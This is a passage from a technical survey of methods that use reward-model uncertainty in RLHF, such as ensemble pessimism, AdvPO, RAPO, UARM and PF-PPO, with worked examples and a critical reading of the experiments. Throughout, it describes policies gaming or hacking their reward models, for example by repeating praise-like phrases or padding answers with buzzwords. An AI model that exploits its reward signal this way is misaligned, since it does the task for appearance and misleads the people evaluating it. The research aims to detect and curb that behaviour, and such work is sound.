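The sum runs over saved checkpoints. The cosine is close to 1 when a training step on the response would also make good validation responses more likely. The influence score is useful because a response can be highly uncertain without mattering to the policy, for example a strange answer the policy will hardly ever give again.

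GPT-4 rated the selected responses from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues converted these ratings to the reward model's scale, so that a 5 became a score near the top of its existing range and a 1 became a score near the bottom. They retrained the reward models to predict the converted scores and then retrained the policy. This method can correct how the responses are ranked, but if the reward model overrates everything the policy writes, the converted scores keep most of that error.

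As a control, the reward models were retrained on a random quarter of the responses, also rated by GPT-4. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, the resulting policies had average gold rewards of 0.69 for helpfulness and 0.61 for harmlessness, compared with 0.83 and 0.80 for the selected quarter. Selecting responses by uncertainty alone or influence alone gave worse results than using both.

The advantage was smaller on tests of instruction following. The Arena-Hard score rose from 11.8 with the random quarter to 13.6 with the selected quarter. These tests are cleaner evidence than the gold-reward comparison, which used the HH-RLHF dataset. Sun and colleagues computed influence with responses from that dataset's test set, so the selection may have favoured responses that resembled the test.

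### When to seek uncertainty and when to avoid it

Sun and colleagues kept the responses with the highest uncertainty, while developers who filter existing preference pairs often remove the most uncertain ones. These practices are compatible because they apply at different stages. Before labelling, high uncertainty can show where a new judgement would give the reward model useful information. Once a pair has a label that nobody will check, high uncertainty may be a sign that training on the pair would do harm.

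Choosing comparisons that the reward model is uncertain about makes sense when three conditions hold. The uncertainty has to be mainly epistemic. The labeller has to be more reliable than the reward model on that kind of comparison. And the model whose uncertainty prompted the request has to be trained on the new label, so that its scores improve before the policy depends on them.

Close comparisons often fail the second condition. Suppose annotators identify the better response 95% of the time when the difference is clear, but only 60% of the time when it is small. For someone with no prior opinion, a label on the clear pair provides 0.49 nats of information about which response is better, and a label on the close pair provides 0.02. But if the reward model already predicts the better response in the clear pair with high confidence, that label also adds little. The most valuable comparisons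 are those that annotators can label reliably and the reward model is uncertain about.

Avoiding responses whose rewards are uncertain makes sense when their labels are fixed and doubtful, or when they will never be labelled. Most responses in policy optimisation are never labelled, because the policy generates far more than anyone can check. Some methods do seek out the most uncertain of these responses, a small share of the total, and send them to a stronger judge during training.

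The best pairs to label also depend on whether they will train a reward model or a policy. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the uncertain pairs chosen by InfoMax were at least as good as random ones for training a reward model, but clearly worse for training a policy with DPO. A reward model can use a close comparison to refine its scores. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and when the two are close in quality, the label of which is preferred may be little better than a guess. A developer who plans to use DPO should therefore favour pairs with a clear difference in quality, and buy labels on uncertain pairs mainly to improve a separate reward model.

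CoAct combines both approaches in the same loop, sending its uncertain pairs to GPT-5 and training directly on most of the others. Choosing part of every batch at random is useful whichever selection rule a developer uses. The developer can then compare training on random pairs with training on the same number of selected pairs to see whether the rule saves labels. Some of the random pairs can also be held back to test the reward model's accuracy and calibration on ordinary prompts, since testing on selected pairs would give misleading results.

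## Lowering the reward where the reward model is unsure

When the reward model is unsure about one of the policy's responses, the most common approach is pessimism, which means giving the response a reward below the mean estimate. This makes the policy less likely to learn from an overestimate, but also less likely to learn from a good response that is unusual. Most published experiments found that pessimism improved results overall. However, nearly all of them measured quality with a gold reward model, and few compared pessimism with ordinary RLHF using an equally well-tuned KL penalty.

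### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores r₁ to rₖ from an ensemble into one reward:

- mean: (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ
- minimum: the lowest of the k scores
- variance penalty: mean − λ × variance.

Suppose five reward models give response A scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and response B scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −2. The variance is 0.005 for A and 7.2 for B.

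| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.8 | B |
| Minimum | 1.9 | −2 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | 2.00 | 2.08 | B |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | −0.80 | A |

With the variance penalty, A scores higher than B when λ is above 0.11. The variances here are calculated by dividing by k − 1. Dividing by k, as Coste and colleagues did, would raise B's reward at λ = 0.5 to −0.08.

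None of the rules shows which reward models are right. The pessimistic rules avoid a serious mistake if B exploits a weakness that four of the models share, but they discard the better response if the score of −2 is the error.

Using the lowest score in the ensemble as the reward requires no penalty coefficient, but it becomes more pessimistic as the ensemble grows. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. If the members' scores don't share a common zero, the minimum may also simply be the score of the member with the lowest offset.

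The variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so the developer has to halve λ to keep the same balance. A value of λ from one paper may therefore be far too large or too small for another reward model.

Much of the variance may also be irrelevant to the choice between responses. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models in the same way and scored the pairs in RewardBench on a scale from 1 to 20. For reasoning prompts, the variance of the chosen response's score averaged 4.71, but the variance of the margin between the two responses averaged only 0.09, so nearly all of the disagreement was common to both responses. For chat prompts the figures were 4.22 and 2.37, so more of the disagreement affected the ranking. A penalty on the raw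 variance may therefore depend mostly on the prompt rather than the response, which is another reason to shift the models' scores to a common zero first.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derived all three rules from a single formula in June 2026. Their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs.

The derivation imagines an adversary who wants to make a response's reward as low as possible. At the start, each of the k scores has a weight of 1/k. The adversary can move weight towards the low scores, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old ones. With qᵢ for the new weights, the pessimistic reward is the lowest achievable value of

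Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ + β Σᵢ qᵢ log(k qᵢ).

The weights must sum to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero under that condition gives qᵢ ∝ exp(−rᵢ/β), so lower scores get exponentially more weight. Putting these weights back into the expression leaves

pessimistic reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the members or, for a reward model that outputs a distribution, over that distribution. For response B with β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the score of −2 from 20% to 99%, and the reward is −0.40. With β = 10, the weight rises only to 31%, and the reward is 2.48.

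The three rules follow from the size of β and the shape of the distribution:

- As β becomes very large, moving weight becomes too expensive, and the formula gives the mean.
- As β approaches zero, moving weight becomes free. The adversary puts everything on the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum.
- For values in between, the formula expands into mean − variance/(2β) + further terms. These further terms depend on features such as skewness and are zero for a normal distribution. What remains is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

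The normal approximation is good when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, and very bad when it is small:

| β | A, exact | B, exact | B, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.77 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.48 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −1.84 | −33.2 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation gives B a reward of −33.2, although no member scored it below −2. The exact formula cannot give a reward below the lowest score, because it comes from reweighting the members' scores.

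Hahami and colleagues show the same failure in an example with ten members. They still recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate anything beyond the variance, and even their estimate of the variance is imprecise. With few members, the exact formula also has the drawback of being less pessimistic on average than it would be with the full distribution. A developer who uses the approximation can stop the reward from falling below the minimum.

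The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β). With β = 1, four members would multiply B's probability by 54.6 and the fifth by 0.14. The mean rule uses the geometric mean of these factors, 16.4, while the pessimistic formula uses their harmonic mean, 0.67.

The argument for pessimism is that policy optimisation favours responses whose rewards are overestimated. Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version, β log E[exp(r/β)], by treating exp(r/β) as a likelihood and taking the Bayesian average over the possible rewards. This version gives B a reward of 3.78, well above its mean.

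In the formula, β scales both the policy's penalty for moving away from the reference policy and the adversary's penalty for moving weight. Hahami and colleagues use the same coefficient for both for simplicity, and they acknowledge that the two need not be equal. A more general version uses cβ for the adversary, with c chosen by the developer, which makes λ equal to 1/(2cβ).

The tied formula is probably much more pessimistic than the settings that have worked in experiments. RLHF runs often use a β from 0.01 to 0.2, for which the formula gives a λ from 50 down to 2.5. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, best-of-n worked best with λ = 0.5, which the formula would give at β = 0.01 only if c were 100. The comparison is rough because reward scales differ between studies.

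### The 2023 experiments with small reward models

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules using a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had done a year earlier. The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, while the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members. The fine-tuned policy generated two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold reward model labelled the better one. In some experiments, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of these labels to simulate disagreement between annotators.

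They first used best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles raised the final gold score above the average for a single reward model by up to about 30% without label noise and about 75% with it. There was no overoptimisation with the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

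Percentages of a reward are hard to interpret because its zero is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report how often each rule's responses had a higher gold score than those chosen or trained with a single reward model. With noisy labels, the 75% gain corresponds to a win rate of only 58%. The table shows the results for several proxy sizes, all with noisy labels and λ = 0.5:

| Method and proxy size | Mean | Variance penalty |
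|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-n, most of the gain came from averaging five reward models, and the penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 points. In PPO, the penalty added 7 to 8 points, probably because PPO moved the policy much further from its starting point, where a single faulty reward model can have more influence on the mean.

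The variance across ensemble members supports this explanation. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean reward, but only 20% with a penalty of λ = 0.1. The penalty kept the policy to responses that the members scored similarly, whether or not those scores were accurate.

Some of the improvement is visible in the responses. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was a major hub for a variety of airlines, an obvious exploit of the reward model. The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but it wrongly placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive to the south.

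The rules needed little tuning, since many values of λ worked about equally well and an ensemble of five reward models did little better than an ensemble of four. Validation loss was not a useful guide to which reward models would lead to overoptimisation when used alone. The model with the highest loss did not, while others with lower losses did.

### Cheaper ensembles

These ensembles were practical because the reward models were small. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one model with three linear heads. The policies from the two approaches reached similar gold scores when the proxy reward model had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold reward model had 6.7 billion. The multi-head model needed one epoch of training, while each member of the full ensemble needed three.

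Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, used five LoRA adapters. Because ordinary adapters tended to learn similar functions, they added a term to the loss that encourages the adapters' weight matrices to point in different directions. They then trained the policy on

mean − λ × (u − average u so far),

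where u is the standard deviation across adapters. Subtracting the average uncertainty means that the penalty lowers the reward only for responses with more uncertainty than usual, and raises it for the rest. Using the standard deviation also makes λ independent of the reward scale.

With ordinary adapters, uncertainty rose quickly early in training and then changed little, so it could not separate good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. With the diverse adapters, it rose more gradually. On summaries of Reddit posts, training on the mean of the diverse ensemble still led to overoptimisation, but adding the penalty eliminated it in runs with four seeds. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model scored these results. In a second test, on helpfulness prompts, the gold reward model had 3 billion parameters and the proxies had 7 billion. Zhai and colleagues chose this gold model because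 it was trained on more data, but a model that was both larger and better trained would be a more convincing substitute for human judgement.

Their reward models have very high calibration errors, 0.48 to 0.52, but these are probably not comparable with other papers' figures. The formulas sort pairs by the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, which would put correct and incorrect predictions in separate bins. Every bin would then have an accuracy of almost 0% or 100%, so even a well-calibrated model would have a large error.

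Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can be too conservative. The proxy score fell when they added it, and they suggest that the policy explored fewer unfamiliar responses, including good ones.

### A worst case for the policy as a whole

Penalising every response separately can exaggerate the risk to the policy. If a reward model gives some feature the wrong weight, it will overrate responses that have the feature and underrate those that lack it. These errors partly cancel in the policy's average reward. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* therefore introduces AdvPO, which finds the single set of reward weights that would be worst for the policy as a whole.

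AdvPO starts from a trained reward model with a linear head, where the reward is θᵀz for weights θ and embedding z. It collects the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses in the preference data into a matrix M, which is the sum of zzᵀ plus a small multiple of the identity. The uncertainty of one response is then

u(x, y) = b × √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z),

where b sets the size of the confidence region. This is close to the Bayesian linear head, except that M contains the embeddings of individual responses rather than the differences within pairs.

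The confidence region contains every θ for which the distance from the trained weights, measured with M, is at most b. AdvPO takes the θ in this region that gives the policy the lowest average reward compared with a set of acceptable reference responses. With g for the policy's average embedding minus the reference responses' average embedding, the solution is

worst-case advantage = θᵀg − b × √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g),

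with θ now standing for the trained weights. Training also keeps the usual KL penalty.

For example, let b = 1 and let M have 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Half of the policy's responses have the embedding (1, 1) and half have (1, −1). Each response has an uncertainty of 0.51, so a penalty on individual responses would lower the average reward by 0.51. But the average embedding is (1, 0), which has an uncertainty of 0.10, because any error in the weight on the second feature raises the estimated reward of one half of the responses as much as it lowers that of the other. If the reference responses also average (1, 0), AdvPO's penalty is zero. AdvPO therefore penalises a policy when its average embedding moves away from the reference average in an uncertain direction, but not when the uncertain differences between individual responses cancel out.

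The theory behind u assumes an infinitely wide network, and the bound includes a constant that AdvPO ignores. The team treated b² as a hyperparameter, tried values of 1, 5, 10 and 15, and chose one that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave a high reward on validation prompts.

They first tested the method with gold reward models of 13 billion parameters and proxies of 7 billion, after flipping 30% of the labels. The method's uncertainty estimate rose as the proxy and gold scores diverged. Uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries. With the KL penalty switched off to provoke as much overoptimisation as possible, the gold score eventually fell with PPO but stayed high with AdvPO.

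A second test used reward models trained on human preferences and a KL coefficient of 0.05. GPT-4 compared the policies' responses twice, with the order swapped. When its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people decided by majority vote. The test used 200 prompts from HH-RLHF and 100 Reddit posts. The table gives AdvPO's wins, ties and losses in percent:

| AdvPO's opponent | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
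|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Same uncertainty, applied to each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

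AdvPO won more often than it lost against every opponent. But on summaries, its lead over PPO fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used the reference responses, which were the preferred summaries from the dataset. Much of the improvement on summaries therefore seems to come from the reference responses rather than the uncertainty estimate. The 16-point lead was a 55–39 split on only 100 prompts. By a sign test, two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time.

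The comparison with penalties on individual responses does not fully isolate the effect of penalising the policy as a whole, because the per-response method had no reference responses. Against PPO, penalising each response with the same uncertainty estimate won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 27% on HH-RLHF, and won 50% and lost 30% on summaries. The LoRA ensemble lost heavily, which conflicts with the results Zhai and colleagues reported for it, though the AdvPO team used their own implementation.

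### An uncertainty estimate based on overlap

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, trained a single 8-billion-parameter reward model to output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. (This is not the group that used GPT-4 to relabel the policy's responses.) Unlike earlier reward models that output both values, theirs learns from preference pairs alone. It predicts the probability that response 1 is preferred to response 2 by averaging sigmoid(m), where the margin m is normally distributed with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and standard deviation √(σ₁² + σ₂²). Training tends to reduce σ when the model ranks a pair correctly and to increase it when the model ranks a pair wrongly.

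They did not use σ directly as the penalty, because a given σ matters less when responses have very different means. Instead they measured how much each response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other recent responses. For two responses, the overlap is

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The uncertainty u is the average overlap, and the policy's reward is μ − λu.

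This definition can give an unusually high score a smaller penalty than a typical one, which is worrying because exploits are often found among the highest scores. Suppose the recent responses all have μ = 0 and σ = 1. Another response like them has u = 1, while a response with μ = 4 has u = 0.14 if σ = 1 and u = 0.54 even if σ = 4.

The estimate nevertheless changed as expected in tests on whole datasets. When Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, average uncertainty rose until half of the labels were reversed, then fell as the labels increasingly agreed on the opposite preference. Uncertainty was also higher on mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. An ensemble of five reward models showed neither pattern clearly.

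On RewardBench, the new model's accuracy was 84.2%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the mean of five. Taking the minimum of the five reduced accuracy to 82.4%, so this form of pessimism made the ranking of ordinary pairs slightly worse. In policy training, the win rate with an ordinary reward model peaked at about step 600 and then fell. With the new model and its penalty, the win rate rose for longer, and its peak was higher than with the ordinary model or any other uncertainty-aware reward model tested. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model also became excessively cautious, while the policy trained with the new model still answered normally.

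### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee and colleagues studied the probability that policy optimisation produces a policy worse than the reference policy, which they call the risk. In an example with three possible responses, the worst one had the highest and most uncertain reward estimate. The risk was 39% when optimisation ignored uncertainty and 0.15% when it took uncertainty into account.

They proved that when reward errors follow a normal distribution and the policy moves only a little, the risk is lowest if movement costs more for responses with uncertain rewards. To get a similar effect in PPO, their method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), replaces the reward with

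score = (r − c) / variance,

where c is the average reward for the prompt, weighted by 1/variance. Suppose a third response C scores 1.0 with the same variance as A. The scores are then about 100 for A, 0.2 for B and −100 for C. Subtracting a penalty would have changed B's position in the ranking, but dividing mainly reduces its influence on the update.

Banerjee and colleagues compared RAPO with plain PPO and with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. They used an ensemble of twenty 1-billion-parameter reward models, and the gold reward model from AlpacaFarm measured the risk. The radius limits how far the policy can move, in terms of KL divergence:

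| Policy and radius | PPO | Variance penalty | RAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.148 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 2 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.187 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 8 | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.247 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 2 | 0.472 | 0.462 | 0.058 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 8 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

The variance penalty made almost no difference. This result is the strongest published evidence against it, although Banerjee and colleagues tried only one value of λ on language models. A larger value might have helped, but in their simulations with 50 possible responses, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increased the risk from 0.17 to 0.29.

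RAPO did much better with the larger policy. But the table doesn't show how much the policies improved, and a developer may accept a slightly higher risk for a larger average gain. The theory also holds only for small changes to the policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* studies a related method and found that the method reduced the variance of the policies' returns about 16-fold when reward uncertainty was high, but the improvement was smaller when uncertainty was low.

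### Comparison with a tuned KL penalty

The KL penalty already limits overoptimisation without an uncertainty estimate. Pessimism is worth the extra work only if it achieves something that a better choice of β would not.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. The KL penalty is the same for a shift towards A as for an equal shift towards B, however uncertain their rewards are. It can even raise the reward of a bad response. If the policy samples a response that it now produces half as often as the reference policy does, the logarithm in the penalty is negative, so the penalty adds 0.69β to the reward. Zhai and colleagues argue that this makes the KL penalty weak on poor, unfamiliar responses, whose rewards are also the most likely to be wrong. An uncertainty penalty can lower the reward of these responses directly.

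The experiments give only partial support:

| Study | How it measured quality | Role of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Gold reward model | Several values of β for each method |
| Zhai and colleagues | Gold reward models | Results plotted against KL divergence |
| AdvPO, synthetic labels | Gold reward models | Switched off |
| AdvPO, human preferences | GPT-4, with people deciding unclear cases | β set to 0.05 |
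| Sun and colleagues | Win rate | Kept alongside the uncertainty penalty |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Gold reward model | Five limits on movement for each method |

Coste and colleagues made the most direct comparison. With noisy labels and a single reward model, PPO needed a β of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. The minimum and the variance penalty needed only 0.01. They matched or beat the average result for a single reward model at every β tested, and their advantage was largest at small values. The gain therefore held across a reasonable search over β, at least as measured by the gold reward model.

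Coste and colleagues compared gold scores at the end of training, after 3,000 steps, but a developer using ordinary RLHF with a single reward model could have stopped the run at its peak. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, so a well-tuned baseline should include stopping at the best point. Finding that point requires reliable evaluations during training, however. Some ensemble runs stayed stable for 10,000 steps, which is useful to a developer who can't afford frequent human evaluation.

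Comparing policies at the same KL divergence avoids much of this problem. If the KL penalty mainly sets how far a policy moves along a fixed curve of quality against KL divergence, a method that reaches higher quality at the same divergence is doing more than limiting how far the policy moves. On summaries, Zhai and colleagues reached higher gold scores at a lower KL divergence than ordinary RLHF did. Part of that advantage may come from the ensemble's mean being a better reward estimate than the single reward model used in the ordinary run. Banerjee and colleagues found that RAPO was safer than PPO at nearly every radius, but their variance penalty was not.

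Only the AdvPO study had people judge the policies, and they decided only the cases that GPT-4 had left unclear. The study kept β fixed, so it does not show whether a different KL penalty would have helped PPO as much.

A fair test would use the same ensemble for both policies. The baseline policy would train on the ensemble's mean reward, and the developer would choose the best β and stopping point. The pessimistic policy would get the same number of trials to choose β, λ and a stopping point. People would then compare the two policies' responses without knowing which policy produced which response.

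Shuffling the penalties among responses to the same prompt would test for side effects, as it would for the weights in UDPO. The AdvPO paper notes that subtracting from the reward can act like a lower learning rate, and rescales the rewards to compensate for this side effect.

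## Reweighting, discarding or re-judging single responses during training

GRPO compares each response with its group's average, so one wrong score changes the advantages of all the other responses. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with four responses to a request for a brief and practical tip. The reward model gives 8.0 to a short, useful response and 20.0 to an unusual one that isn't brief and is full of bold text and buzzwords. The group mean is 9.0, so the bad response gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one gets −0.15. Without the bad response, the mean would be 5.3, so training would have reinforced the good one.

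A variance penalty is meant to fix this by lowering the reward of 20.0. Other methods leave the reward unchanged and instead change how much the response counts in the update, discard some responses, or get a second judgment from a stronger model.

### Prediction intervals as a measure of noise

UARM, a method from Pan and colleagues, gives every response a prediction interval, a range of scores meant to contain its true rating. Responses with wide intervals get less weight in GRPO.

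The reward model has quantile heads, trained with the same loss Dorka used, and the median serves as the reward. This loss compares each predicted quantile with a number, so every training response needs a numeric rating, and pairwise preferences alone are not enough.

The gaps between neighbouring quantiles all hold the same share of the predicted probability. With 20 gaps, each holds 5%. If the predictions were perfect, 18 gaps would contain the true rating 90% of the time. To correct for imperfect predictions, UARM uses conformal calibration, which sets the intervals from errors on held-out ratings:

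1. For each held-out response, take the narrowest single gap, then the narrowest block of two neighbouring gaps, and so on. Record how many gaps it takes for the block to contain the actual rating.
2. Sort these counts and pick the one that covers the target share of responses. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out responses, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new response, use the narrowest block with that many gaps as the interval.

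If the quantiles are too close together, more ratings fall outside the narrow blocks and the count rises to 19 or 20. The count is the same for every new response, but the interval's width varies.

During policy training, UARM treats the width as measurement noise and estimates how much of the variation within the group is real:

noise varianceᵢ = (interval widthᵢ / 1.645)², for 90% intervals

signal variance = variance of the group's rewards − average noise variance, but never below a small positive number

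weightᵢ = signal variance / (signal variance + noise varianceᵢ)

Aᵢ = weightᵢ × (rᵢ − group mean) / √(signal variance).

The first formula seems to contain a mistake. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.645, but a normal distribution's 90% interval is 2 × 1.645 standard deviations wide, so the resulting noise variance is four times too large.

The formulas also solve only half of the problem in the example. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 12 for the bad response and 1 for the other three. The variance of the rewards is about 44 and the average noise variance is 36.75, which leaves a signal variance of about 7. The bad response's weight is 0.05, and its advantage falls from +1.66 to about +0.20. But the group mean is still 9.0, so the good response still has a negative advantage, and dividing by the smaller signal variance makes it more negative, at −0.33. Applying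 the same weights to the mean would lower it to about 5.6 and make the good response's advantage positive. RAPO, the method that divides by the variance, already weights its average in a similar way.

One very uncertain response can also remove most of the training signal from its whole group. If the noise in the bad response's reward had a standard deviation of 14, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the rewards, and all four advantages would be close to zero. This helps when the four scores differ by less than the reward model's error, since ordinary GRPO would magnify those differences, but it wastes useful information when three of the scores are reliable.

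### What the UARM experiments measured

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but they don't test this in their experiments. They report only how well the reward model predicted ratings in existing datasets, and they leave policy training to future work.

They started from an existing Llama 3 reward model, held out 20% of each training set for calibration and compared UARM with twelve other uncertainty estimators. Each method selected the half of the test responses about which it was most certain. The table shows R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained within that half:

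| Method | HelpSteer, helpfulness | UltraFeedback, overall score | PKU-SafeRLHF, severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random half, no uncertainty estimate | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Standard conformal quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best of the twelve on each dataset | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM did best on all three datasets, though its lead over the strongest competitor was small on the first two. Like the ranking score in *RewardUQ*, this measure also improves when predictions are more accurate, regardless of the quality of the uncertainty estimate. On UltraFeedback, the published errors imply that ratings had a variance of about 1.9 in UARM's half and 3.4 in the random half, so UARM partly selected responses whose ratings varied less. The fall in squared error from 1.48 to 0.38 therefore overstates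 the improvement, although R², which accounts for the difference in variance, still rose.

### What the coverage guarantee leaves out

If the held-out and new responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, conformal calibration guarantees that 90% intervals contain the true rating at least 90% of the time on average. Policy training breaks this condition because it changes which responses the policy produces.

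In the earlier example, a flaw starts in one response in 1,000 and grows to 13% of responses after optimisation. If the intervals miss the true rating on every flawed response, they could still be correctly calibrated to 90% coverage on the starting policy's responses. After training, average coverage would be about 78%, and coverage of the flawed responses would still be zero.

Even without any shift, intervals with 90% coverage on average can nearly always miss for some responses. Pan and colleagues also prove a stronger result about coverage for individual responses, but it holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it requires the learned quantiles to approach the true ones and the ratings for each response to have a single peak. Ratings that cluster around two different scores violate the last condition.

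As with Dorka's quantile heads, the interval won't necessarily widen on an unfamiliar response. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift could make UARM less reliable and propose updating the calibration during training. That would require new ratings of the current policy's responses.

### Discarding responses with middling scores

A method from 2024 uses the reward score itself as a guide to reliability, so it needs no separate uncertainty estimate. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, sampled ten solutions to each of 164 programming problems and compared their rewards with whether the code worked. Across repeated samples, the success rate was consistent for responses with high or low rewards but varied more for those with middling rewards.

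Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfectly calibrated reward model. In a group of 100 responses, the observed success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only about 2 if it is 5% or 95%. Middling scores may therefore be less informative even when they aren't wrong.

PF-PPO samples several responses to each prompt, ranks them by reward and selects some for standard PPO training. The "best-random" strategy takes the top response half the time and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. The "best-worst" strategy takes the top or the bottom response with equal probability.

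These are the percentages of problems solved at the first attempt by a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek policy:

| Training method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 74.2 | 70.8 | 15.2 |
| PPO, one response per prompt | 78.1 | 73.8 | 25.2 |
| PPO, all sampled responses | 80.2 | 75.0 | 29.8 |
| PF-PPO, best only | 75.8 | 71.7 | 16.8 |
| PF-PPO, best-random | 82.9 | 75.9 | 33.0 |
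| PF-PPO, best-worst | 82.4 | 76.2 | 30.4 |

Sampling several responses per prompt helps by itself, so the fair baseline for best-random is PPO on all sampled responses. Best-random solved four or five more of the 164 HumanEval problems than this baseline, and about five more of the 160 LeetCode problems. Zhang and colleagues reported each method's best result from five epochs on each benchmark, which makes such small differences less certain. Training only on the best responses did badly, which they attribute to the lack of bad examples.

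The paper recommends choosing a filter before training by measuring R² between rewards and true scores on the responses that each filter keeps. But keeping only the extremes increases the spread of rewards, which raises R² even if the reward model's errors stay the same size. The paper also gives two R² values for best-random with the same starting policy, 0.922 and 0.841. The lower value would rank best-random below no filtering, although the policy trained with it solved the most HumanEval problems.

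In a broader test with a Doubao model, PF-PPO raised accuracy on 1,525 instruction-following tasks by 1.7 points to 49.6%. The baseline was PPO with one response per prompt, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filter and how much from the extra sampling.

Programs can now provide the reward for most coding tasks, so the results matter mainly for what they suggest about open-ended tasks, where high scores are less trustworthy. In the example with the brief tip, best-worst would train on the bad response half the time and never on the good one. Before using such a filter, a developer should have people check a sample of the highest-scoring responses.

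### Discounting advantages whose sign could change

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage and so reverse the update. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO in which the advantage is simply the reward minus the group mean.

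With a linear head, the advantage is Aᵢ = θᵀ(zᵢ − z̄), where θ holds the head's weights, zᵢ is the response's embedding and z̄ is the group's average embedding. A change to θ has the most effect when it points along zᵢ − z̄. The smallest change that flips the sign therefore has the length

flip distanceᵢ = |Aᵢ| / Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the length of zᵢ − z̄.

SignCert-PO assumes that θ could be wrong by up to some tolerance t, in whichever direction is worst for that response. This gives

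adjusted advantageᵢ = Aᵢ × (1 − t / flip distanceᵢ).

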